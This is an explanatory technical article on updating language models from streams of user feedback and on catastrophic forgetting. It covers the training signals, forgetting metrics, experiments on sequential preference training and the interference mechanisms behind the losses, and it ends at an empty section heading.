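# Continual learning from user feedback and catastrophic forgetting in deep models

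## How a model is updated from a stream of user feedback

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive over time, so that it gains new abilities without losing old ones. For a language model such as those behind ChatGPT, an obvious source of new data is its users, who rate answers, correct them, rewrite them or ask again. A feedback stream is a series of these reactions that a developer uses, in order, to update the model. These updates risk catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on newer data. Researchers first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models are no less prone to it, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*.

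### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model is a neural network, a calculation whose result depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Its input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers.

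The weights start out as random numbers. Training improves them with the help of a loss, a single number that is large when the output is poor. The usual loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

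new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Pretraining repeats this step over an estimated 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). The gradient is computed only from the examples in the current batch, so it contains no information about other abilities that depend on the same weights.

### From the frozen model to the update cycle

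Developers usually finish training a model before release. They pretrain it, fine-tune it on example answers and human judgments so that it behaves like an assistant, and then freeze its weights and deploy it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a 2026 paper on learning after deployment, calls the result "a static artifact". Telling a chatbot that its answer was good does not change its weights, as Transformer points out. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and add them to the prompt. Freezing the weights also prevents hostile users from directly teaching the model bad behaviour.

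A model's weights change only when the developer trains it again. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in about a year. The April 2025 update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Krishnamurthy's claim that only curated data and paid annotators' labels train the core model cannot be true in general.

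To learn from a stream of user feedback, a developer retrains the model in a regular cycle. The developer serves the current model and records what users do. Software converts the records into a training signal, a training run changes the weights, and tests compare the new version with the old one. If the new version passes, the developer deploys it, and users' reactions to it become the data for the next round.

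The interval between rounds ranges from a single user reply to two or three months. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that updates the model each time the user replies. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a nightly cycle for small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. During the day the model attempts 30 tasks and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge picks the attempts worth learning from, and at night the model trains on them for at most 40 steps. Most mornings it is tested on tasks that never enter training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. OpenAI's five updates averaged one every two or three months.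 Shorter intervals keep the data closer to on-policy, meaning that the model in training also produced the answers, but each update rests on fewer reactions.

### Kinds of feedback

User reactions come in several forms, and a developer can do different things with each.

| Kind | Example | Possible training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A user clicks thumbs-down on an answer | A reward of −1 |
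| Preference pair | A user sees two answers to one prompt and picks the second | One better and one worse answer |
| Correction | "You should have checked the file first" | A hint about how the answer should change |
| Edit | A doctor rewrites part of a drafted clinical note | The new text as a target, or old and new text as a pair |
| Accept or reject | A programmer keeps a suggested line of code, or deletes it | A reward of +1 or −1 |
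| Follow-up message | A user asks the same question again in other words | A sign of dissatisfaction, or material for a better answer |

The simplest use is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer. The loss is the one from pretraining, summed over the tokens of the answer:

loss = −log π(y | x)

This suits cases where the user has supplied a good answer, as with an edit. But an edit is not always a good training target. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted clinical documents, warns against treating every clinician's edit as the correct text.

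A rating supplies no better answer, only a verdict on the one the model gave. Here a developer can use a reward-weighted policy gradient. The model produces an answer y, the answer gets a reward r, and the loss is

loss = −r × log π(y | x)

The step makes the answer more likely when r = +1 and less likely when r = −1. In practice, developers subtract the average reward first. If eight answers in ten get a thumbs-up and two get a thumbs-down, the average is 0.6, so an approved answer counts for only +0.4 and a rejected one for −1.6. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also treats edits as a reward signal, with a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user had to change. When users leave no feedback, developers can use a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgments to score answers.

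For preference pairs the common method is DPO, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Write y⁺ for the better answer, y⁻ for the worse one, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen reference copy from before the update. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer picks. The bracket measures how much further the model has moved towards the better answer than towards the worse one since the update began. At the start it is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the value in Kongsilp's experiments, the same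 shift only brings the loss down to 0.63, so training goes on pushing the model away from the reference.

### KL divergence, and learning from what a user writes

To say how far an update has moved a policy, researchers use KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

KL divergence measures how much an update changes a model's output probabilities. If the old model answers a prompt yes with probability 0.8 and no with 0.2, and an update moves both to 0.5, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed, and 1.15 if they had moved to 0.1 and 0.9. Measuring the divergence of the old policy from the new in the first case gives 0.19 instead of 0.22. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence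 from the reward, which rewards the model for pleasing users but penalises departures from its earlier behaviour. Krishnamurthy compares this penalty to an elastic band. The DPO loss is derived from the same objective, which is why it contains a reference model.

KL divergence can also be used to learn from ordinary sentences. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies YES and adds a whole sentence, and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The method computes the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, first with the original prompt and then with the objection added. A token's signal is the log of the second probability minus the log of the first. If the probability of a superfluous word falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is −2.3, and the update makes the word less likely even when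 no objection is present. In effect, the training reduces the KL divergence between the model without the objection and the same model with it.

A message like "you should have checked the file first" can help train a model in two ways at once. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes several times on whether the user's reaction was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes a reward. If the message also contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a hint, which is used in the same way as the objection in the water example.

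### LoRA adapters

A gradient step does not have to change every weight in the model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. Most of a model's weights are in large tables, or matrices. To each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train. The low rank limits the change to a few directions, however long the training lasts.

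Kongsilp's nightly loop trains only a rank-8 adapter on the top eight layers of the network. Adapters take little storage, and a developer can remove one to get the original model back. But this doesn't protect the model while the adapter is on, because the adapter affects every answer, including answers on subjects the new feedback never touched. Transformer likens LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

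### How a feedback stream differs from ordinary training data

Ordinary training data form a fixed set, which the software shuffles so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole and old and new subjects affect the weights together. User feedback arrives in order, so the model trains on this week's reactions without last week's unless somebody has stored them. *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe's survey for practitioners, explains that further training is unlikely to cause forgetting if the new data resemble the original data, but very likely to if they come from a different distribution.

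The stream is also uneven. In exam season, a chatbot may get plenty of feedback on homework and hardly any on travel plans, and people complain far more than they praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried a request again and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise.

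Not every complaint should change the model for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than pointing out an error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model judge whether complaints from real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. On these complaints, a small model resolved 26% of the problems when it revised its answers without the user's comment and 53% when it had the comment. A single message can contain both general fixes and preferences that hold only under certain conditions, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, first split each message into parts and then train a separate LoRA adapter on each type.

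User feedback also differs from the data in continual learning experiments in two less obvious ways. The experiments usually present data as a sequence of separate tasks, so a method can take special measures when one task ends, but users don't signal when a task ends. Users can also react only to what the model produced. If an update mistakenly makes a certain kind of answer rare, feedback on that kind of answer becomes rare too, and the next update has little data to correct the mistake.

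### Fixed datasets and live loops

Much of the research on learning from user conversations has not dealt with a stream. One example is Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a method from Jin and colleagues at Meta. When a user had expressed dissatisfaction with an answer, a model rewrote it using the user's message, and the rewrite and the original formed a preference pair. For requests without any follow-up, the model wrote 64 answers, a reward model scored them against a summary of that user's past preferences, and the best and worst became the pair. Jin and colleagues then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these pairs.

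Ten human participants preferred the models trained by the two routes to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the users. In a test on real users' queries, with a strong model as judge, rewriting with the user's message won 52.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT's original answers, while rewriting without it won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction-following test, the two scores were nearly the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. Using a reward model to discard bad rewrites mattered more, and most of the gain disappeared without it.

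All of this work used a fixed dataset. The users in WildChat had talked to ChatGPT, and the researchers kept their messages but had Llama write new answers, so the recorded complaints are paired with answers the users never saw. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from having a deployed model keep learning from its own conversations.

This has only partly changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues got their real-user results by training on about 14,000 logged conversations, and used simulated users to test updates during use. Wang and colleagues update a running agent, but they also simulate the users in their main tests. Li and colleagues' method, from August 2026, again learns from stored logs. Kongsilp, in November 2026, followed nightly updates for up to a year, using only simulated users. Some commercial products do update their models repeatedly from real users' feedback, but their makers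 publish much less about it.

Methods for reducing forgetting fall into three families, whatever the source of the feedback. Regularisation adds a penalty to training that keeps the model's weights or behaviour close to an earlier version, as the KL penalty does. Replay mixes stored or regenerated old examples into the training on new ones. Kongsilp's model, for instance, trains again every night on its 150 most recent training examples. Parameter isolation uses separate weights for new learning and keeps the others fixed.

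## What counts as catastrophic forgetting

To compare these remedies, a developer has to measure the damage an update does. A lower score shows forgetting only if the model had the ability earlier, training on newer data weakened it, and the old behaviour is still the right one. The last condition can easily fail with user feedback, because users change their minds.

### The table of scores

Researchers usually train a model on a series of tasks, keep a separate test for each task, and run all the tests after every update. This gives a table in which R(t, i) is the score on task i after update t. For example, a developer might update a chatbot with feedback on homework, then travel plans, then code. Each score would be the share of test questions the chatbot answered correctly.

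| | Homework | Travel plans | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (homework) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After update 2 (travel plans) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After update 3 (code) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The average final score is the mean of the bottom row, 0.69. It gives no hint that homework got worse. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore define forgetting as the best earlier score minus the current one. With T as the latest update:

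forgetting on task i = max over t < T of R(t, i) − R(T, i)

For homework this is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, and for travel plans 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, so the average is 0.145. An older measure, backward transfer, comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. It compares the final score with the score right after the model learned the task:

backward transfer on task i = R(T, i) − R(i, i)

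Here backward transfer is −0.20 for homework and −0.05 for travel plans, or −0.125 on average. The loss looks smaller because backward transfer doesn't count the rise to 0.84 that came with the travel update. A positive value would mean that later training improved an old task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call large negative backward transfer catastrophic forgetting, but they don't say how large it has to be.

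A model can also avoid forgetting by learning very little. Suppose a second chatbot scored 0.69 on both homework and travel plans, kept those scores, and then scored only 0.70 on code. Its average would be the same as the first chatbot's, and its forgetting would be zero. To catch this, Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence, the gap on the newest task between the model and a reference model trained on all the data together. If the reference model scored 0.85 on code, intransigence would be 0.07 for the first chatbot and 0.15 for the second.

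In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, its average final accuracy was 0.53 and its backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. With the data from all the tasks shuffled together, five passes gave an accuracy of 0.89.

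Forgetting also depends on the order of the tasks. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on the same text classification tasks in two orders. Plain sequential training with LoRA ended with an average score of 34.5 and forgetting of 44.9 in one order, and an average score of 55.8 and forgetting of 19.8 in the other. A developer who trains a model on user feedback can't choose the order in which the feedback arrives.

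Accuracy on earlier classes can drop because the test has become harder. A classifier that must choose among 100 kinds of object will make more mistakes on the first ten than it did when those were the only options, even if it has forgotten nothing. For this reason, *Class-incremental learning*, a 2020 survey of image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, prefers average accuracy to the forgetting measure.

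A model's behaviour may also change while its score stays the same. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that does not use scores. Their test trains a model on data generated from its own predictions, then compares its predictions before and after, for example with KL divergence. The data contain nothing that the model did not already predict, so if its predictions shift on average, the update has destroyed information. They prove that exact Bayesian updating passes this test, and their experiments show that ordinary gradient training fails it even when the data distribution stays the same. They also found that networks learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting. The definition is cleaner than the score-based ones, but it doesn't identify which abilities a chatbot has lost, so scores remain the practical choice for developers.

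### A retention test for a stream

Backward transfer requires the model's score at the end of each task, but a feedback stream has no task endings. The developer can instead run a retention test after every update, using a fixed set of old tasks kept out of training. The table then has a row for each update and a column for each group of test questions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing more often than once per task, which makes each column a curve over time. Kongsilp's morning tests on tasks outside the training set serve the same purpose.

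The table also needs a row for the model before its first update. Most of a chatbot's abilities come from pretraining, and training on the stream may damage them. The questions and the scoring must also stay the same. If the developer switches to a stricter judge halfway through, scores will fall even if the model has forgotten nothing.

When a model is updated often, its best earlier score becomes a misleading baseline. Suppose its true score stays at 0.80, but chance moves each measurement by about 0.02. The best of 100 nightly measurements will be about 0.85, so the formula will give a forgetting of about 0.05 even though the model has forgotten nothing. Comparing with the average of several early measurements avoids this. With any baseline, the formula misses the loss of abilities that the test doesn't measure.

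### Other reasons for a worse answer

A chatbot can lose information without any change to its weights. A language model reads only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software often drops the oldest messages, and the model answers as if the user had never sent them. Sanati and colleagues would count something close to this as forgetting, since one of their thought experiments is a five-bit memory that overwrites old bits when it is full. But training on newer data did not cause this loss, and pasting the message back into the prompt restores the information at once, whereas abilities lost from the weights are harder to recover.

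Training on wrong examples also lowers scores, and it does change the weights. If users approve a false answer about tax law and the model learns it, the model has learned what was in the data. Where scores fall can help distinguish this from forgetting, because bad examples mainly affect the subjects they cover, while forgetting can also affect subjects absent from the new data.

Loss of plasticity affects new learning rather than old abilities. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The difficulty stayed the same over time. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. Forgetting can't explain this, because each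 test covered only the task the network had just learned. In a second experiment, the team introduced 100 classes of picture, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones. The network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes. Resetting a few little-used units at each step, a method the researchers call continual backpropagation, removed the gap.

Language models also lose plasticity, but only after training on a lot of text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a separate copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation, and recorded how fast it learned. The larger models at first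 got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it, the larger ones later. The decline also appeared in the three smaller models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

From these results they derived a formula for when the decline begins. It gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. A million user conversations of 1,000 tokens each total only a billion tokens. If the formula holds for training on user feedback, a model will start forgetting long before it suffers this kind of plasticity loss. The formula may not hold for reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant robot with PPO, an algorithm that developers use to train language models on human feedback. The robot improved for about 3 million steps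 and then its performance collapsed, although the task never changed.

### When users change their minds

Suppose a user asks for short answers in March and long ones in June. The developer's test measures the share of this user's answers that are short, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after the June update. The formula gives a forgetting of 0.8, which would count as catastrophic, yet the model has done what the user asked. Sanati and colleagues require that any definition of forgetting exclude justified updates like this one.

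The June update could still cause real forgetting. For example, the model might return to miles even though the user asked for metric units in March and never withdrew that request. It might also give long answers to other users who still want short ones, or lose the ability to write a single sentence when asked. The developer therefore needs to remove only the outdated question from the retention test.

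*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on film preferences. In the WASP system, a second network writes a new LoRA adapter for a user whenever enough new evidence comes in. The researchers changed some of the users' favourite genres in a partly synthetic dataset and left the others alone. On the changed preferences, WASP was right every time and a comparison method 32.9% of the time. On preferences that the update did not mention, WASP scored 99.7% and the comparison method 89.8%. The comparison method had lost some old preferences, but its main fault was failing to adopt the new ones. A single average over both groups would have hidden this difference. The experiment is small, and Xie and colleagues call it preliminary.

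Updating a shared model to follow one user's changing preferences can make it forget what it learned about other users. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who switches from clothing to electronics. Fine-tuning the recommender on the new purchases adapts it to that shopper but makes it forget the unchanged tastes of less active customers.

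It is often hard to know whether an old preference still holds. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 lasting interests. In 77% of cases the person kept returning to the same category, in 13% the interest faded, in 8% a new one grew, and about 1% were short bursts. If real users are similar, a model that always follows the latest signal will drop many preferences that still hold, while a model that never drops old preferences will be out of date in a sizeable minority of cases. These figures measure how much attention people gave to a category, though, not clear reversals such as the one between March and June.

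Failing to adopt a new preference is not forgetting either. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test built on six months of simulated conversations, records the day each preference last came up. It can therefore distinguish between models that never saw a preference, retrieved it wrongly, or failed to update it. To detect failures to update, the test includes the old preference as a tempting wrong answer.

### Which values should win

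A user can settle a preference that concerns only them, but a shared model also follows rules that no single user chose. For such models, Chen and colleagues argue that continual alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model to human preferences and values, is only partly a problem of retention. They distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model stops following a rule it used to follow, from alignment conflict, in which two rules in force can't both be satisfied. They think most current methods deal only with forgetting, leaving "a continual arbitration problem" over which values to keep, update or apply only in some contexts.

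Suppose a chatbot was trained to recommend a doctor before discussing drug doses, but users keep giving the recommendation a thumbs-down, and after some updates the model leaves it out. A retention test that includes the old rule will show a drop, but it can't show whether the model should have kept the rule. Chen and colleagues ask how much weight recent preferences should have against old ones, whether safety rules should override local preferences, and whether one model should apply different norms in different cultures or fields.

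The choice can be implicit in a technical setting, such as the weight of the KL penalty. A larger weight better protects the earlier values from being overridden by the latest feedback. The developer may pick the weight for its good test scores, but it also determines whose preferences count for more.

This argument is weaker for much of what a chatbot can lose, such as arithmetic or Portuguese, because nobody disputes that the loss is a fault. Facts go out of date, so old and new data can conflict even where no values are involved, but facts can usually be checked against something outside the training data. The argument is strongest for safety and style, where the right answer depends on who decides. Chen and colleagues base it on a reading of existing methods rather than on an experiment, and they note that there is no dedicated benchmark for conflicts between norms.

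### Two rounds of preference training

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, 2026) measured how one round of preference training affects what a model learned in the previous round. They used DPO to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on preference pairs for one objective, then continued training the same adapter on preference pairs for a second. They did this for four pairs of objectives, in both orders, for a total of eight runs.

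Two of the datasets set helpfulness against harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, the two objectives come from different sets of prompts. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness pairs often put a refusal next to a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a strong training signal. The researchers took verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, and took instruction-following and honesty, which tend to go together, from UltraFeedback.

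The second round of DPO training used the model from the end of the first round as its reference. For testing, the researchers always used the original Llama model as the reference, so scores from both rounds are on the same scale. The margin is the bracketed term in the DPO loss multiplied by β, here 0.3, and averaged over held-out pairs. It is zero for the original model. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained model favors the better answer more than the original did, so 50% means no change. The last column shows a separate measure, the model's per-token preference for the better answer. All figures are for the objective the model learned first.

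| Dataset | Order of training | Margin after round 1 → round 2 | Accuracy after round 1 → round 2 | Pairs that improved in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 43.1% |
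| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 78.3% |

The largest loss was in HH-RLHF, where the helpful margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after harmlessness training. Dividing by β and undoing the logarithm shows that the odds of the better answer against the worse one were typically about eleven times those in the original model after the first round, but only about twice after the second. Some of the gain survived, so Bhandari and colleagues call this partial rather than catastrophic forgetting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmless margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 even though the second round trained only on helpfulness.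 Both datasets use the same names for the objectives, so the names alone don't predict whether the second round will do damage. Bhandari and colleagues point to the much stronger harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF as an explanation. The preferred "helpful" answers in that dataset are also mostly benign, which may have helped.

Margin and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When the model learned helpfulness first on PKU-SafeRLHF, its helpful margin doubled in the second round while accuracy fell by ten points. Large gains on a few pairs can raise the average margin even when many other pairs get worse. In HelpSteer2, verbosity got worse on both measures, but the preference per token improved on 61% of the pairs.

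Some of the damage came before the second round of training. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training alone lowered the helpful margin to −0.508 and accuracy to 38.1%, so the model was less likely than the original Llama to pick the more helpful answer. A table of scores that began with the first trained objective would not have shown this drop.

The averages also don't show which pairs changed. Bhandari and colleagues split the pairs into four equal groups by how strongly the model preferred the better answer after round one. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the group with the strongest preferences lost the most, 0.093 per token on average, and the weakest group did not change. Some of this is expected, because pairs picked for their high scores have further to fall. But on UltraFeedback the strongest group gained the most, up to 1.027, so the sorting can't explain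 the whole pattern.

Bhandari and colleagues then checked whether the second objective pushed the weights directly against the first. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two objectives' gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. All eight averages lay between −0.007 and +0.028. The adapter moved by 4.5% to 16.1% of its length, also at nearly a right angle to its earlier direction. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest indirect drift instead.

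This evidence is weak. The adapter has about 84 million weights, and in that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine was also near zero on UltraFeedback, where the second round helped the first objective a great deal, so a near-zero cosine doesn't show whether the second round helped or harmed the first objective. The researchers took only five to eight measurements per run, and only on the adapter's weights.

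Two rounds are also too few to show whether the losses on HH-RLHF would keep growing over a stream of 50 updates or level off, or how quickly the model would recover if helpfulness feedback came back. Each run used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. No run trained on both objectives together, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from the order of training and how much from a trade-off that any model would face. The researchers scored fixed answers instead of having the model write new ones, so the results don't show how different its answers would have looked to a user.

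## Interference: why new feedback changes old answers

Interference causes these losses when an update for new data changes weights that old answers depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add. The network had 28 inputs that encoded a problem such as 1 + 3, a hidden layer of 50 units, and 24 outputs that encoded the answer. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone and kept testing it on the ones.

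McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the ones addition facts, then on the twos. One pass through the twos cut its score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%, Hetherington and Seidenberg report in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). By the fifteenth pass the network got none of the ones right, according to French's review of the first decade of research, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). But when McCloskey and Cohen drew the problems at random from the whole set, the same network learned them all. It could learn both sets of facts, so the order of training must have caused the loss.

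The new problems interfered with the old ones because their input codes overlapped. Each digit was represented by three adjacent input units, and the digits 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. The problems 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 therefore activated the same input units except for one each, and nearly all the weights that produced one answer also produced the other.

### How an update for one answer changes another

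A network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, which is why it can handle inputs it has never seen. French traces both this strength and catastrophic forgetting to the shared weights. Because the gradient comes only from the new examples, later steps don't repair an old answer that an earlier step made worse.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose y is the number of warnings a chatbot attaches to an answer:

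y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 for any health question, and x₂ is 1 if the question is also about drug doses. The model has weights w = (1, 1) and has learned to give two warnings on a dose question, so the old item is the input (1, 1) with target 2. A question about stretching has the input (1, 0), so the model gives it one warning. Users complain that it needs none, so the new item is (1, 0) with target 0.

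The developer trains on the new item alone, with the loss ½(y − target)². The gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. The error on the stretching question is w₁, so the gradient is (w₁, 0), and w₂ never changes. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves w₁.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Warnings on stretching | Warnings on doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
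| After one step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After two steps | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| End of training on the new item | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| End of training on both items | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The users get what they asked for, but the answer to the dose question loses one of its two warnings, although nobody complained about that answer. The weights (0, 2) would have satisfied both items, but training on the new item alone can't reach them because its gradient doesn't raise w₂. If the training data also includes the dose question, an error on that question appears after the first step, the resulting gradient raises w₂, and the weights settle at (0, 2).

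The update that damaged the old answers was also the smallest one that satisfies the users. It changed one weight by 1, whereas reaching (0, 2) requires changing both. Keeping changes small therefore does not guarantee that an update preserves old answers.

### The harm from a step

For a network of any size, a Taylor expansion gives an estimate of the harm. Take a single weight first. If the old loss has a certain slope and curvature at the current weight, a small change d alters the loss by about slope × d + ½ × curvature × d². With many weights, d is the list of all the changes, g is the gradient of the old loss, and H, called the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights:

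change in old loss ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd

The first term, g · d, multiplies each weight's slope by its change and adds up the results. It can be positive or negative, so the new training may harm the old task or help it. The second term adds up dᵢ × Hᵢⱼ × dⱼ over all pairs of weights. It can't be negative at a minimum of the loss.

If the model has learned the old task well, its weights are near a minimum of that task's loss. The gradient there is close to zero, so the first-order term nearly vanishes and the curvature term dominates. The harm then grows with the square of the update's length, so an update twice as long in the same direction does about four times the damage.

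In the warnings model, the old loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². At (1, 1) its gradient is (0, 0), and all four entries of H are 1, so dᵀHd equals (d₁ + d₂)². The users' update, d = (−1, 0), therefore raises the old loss by 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Computing the loss directly at (0, 1) also gives ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. The update d = (−1, 1), which moves the weights to (0, 2), leaves the old loss unchanged because d₁ + d₂ is zero. The old loss is steeply curved in some directions and flat in others, and even a long move along a flat direction does not increase it.

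*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) uses this expansion to show that forgetting is at most half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared distance the weights move. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models fine-tuned on one task and then another. Models tended to forget more when they learned a safety task first than when they learned a capability task first, possibly because curvature was sharper after the safety task. One safety dataset, SaferDialogues, left lower curvature, and the models forgot less of it.

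Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured how much each term contributes. He trained small image networks to distinguish two classes of images, then trained them on another two. After 20 steps on the new task, he computed both terms for the old one. When a network had learned the old task to at least 97% accuracy, the curvature term made up 65% to 90% of the estimated change. In one small network that had reached only 78%, the slope term made up 57% when each task had its own outputs. In that case, the old task's gradient was almost as long as the new task's, whereas in the well-trained networks it was 2% to 7% as long.

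Both cases probably occur in a feedback stream. A chatbot learns arithmetic thoroughly in pretraining, so an update harms that skill mainly through the curvature of its loss. A correction from last week may be only half learned if the model trained on it for a few dozen steps. The loss on that correction then still has a slope, so this week's update can strengthen the correction or undo it, depending on the update's direction.

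The expansion is accurate only for small changes to the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can move the weights so far that higher-order terms dominate. H is also too large to compute in full for a large model. With a billion weights, it has a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods use rough substitutes.

### Why perpendicular gradients do not rule out forgetting

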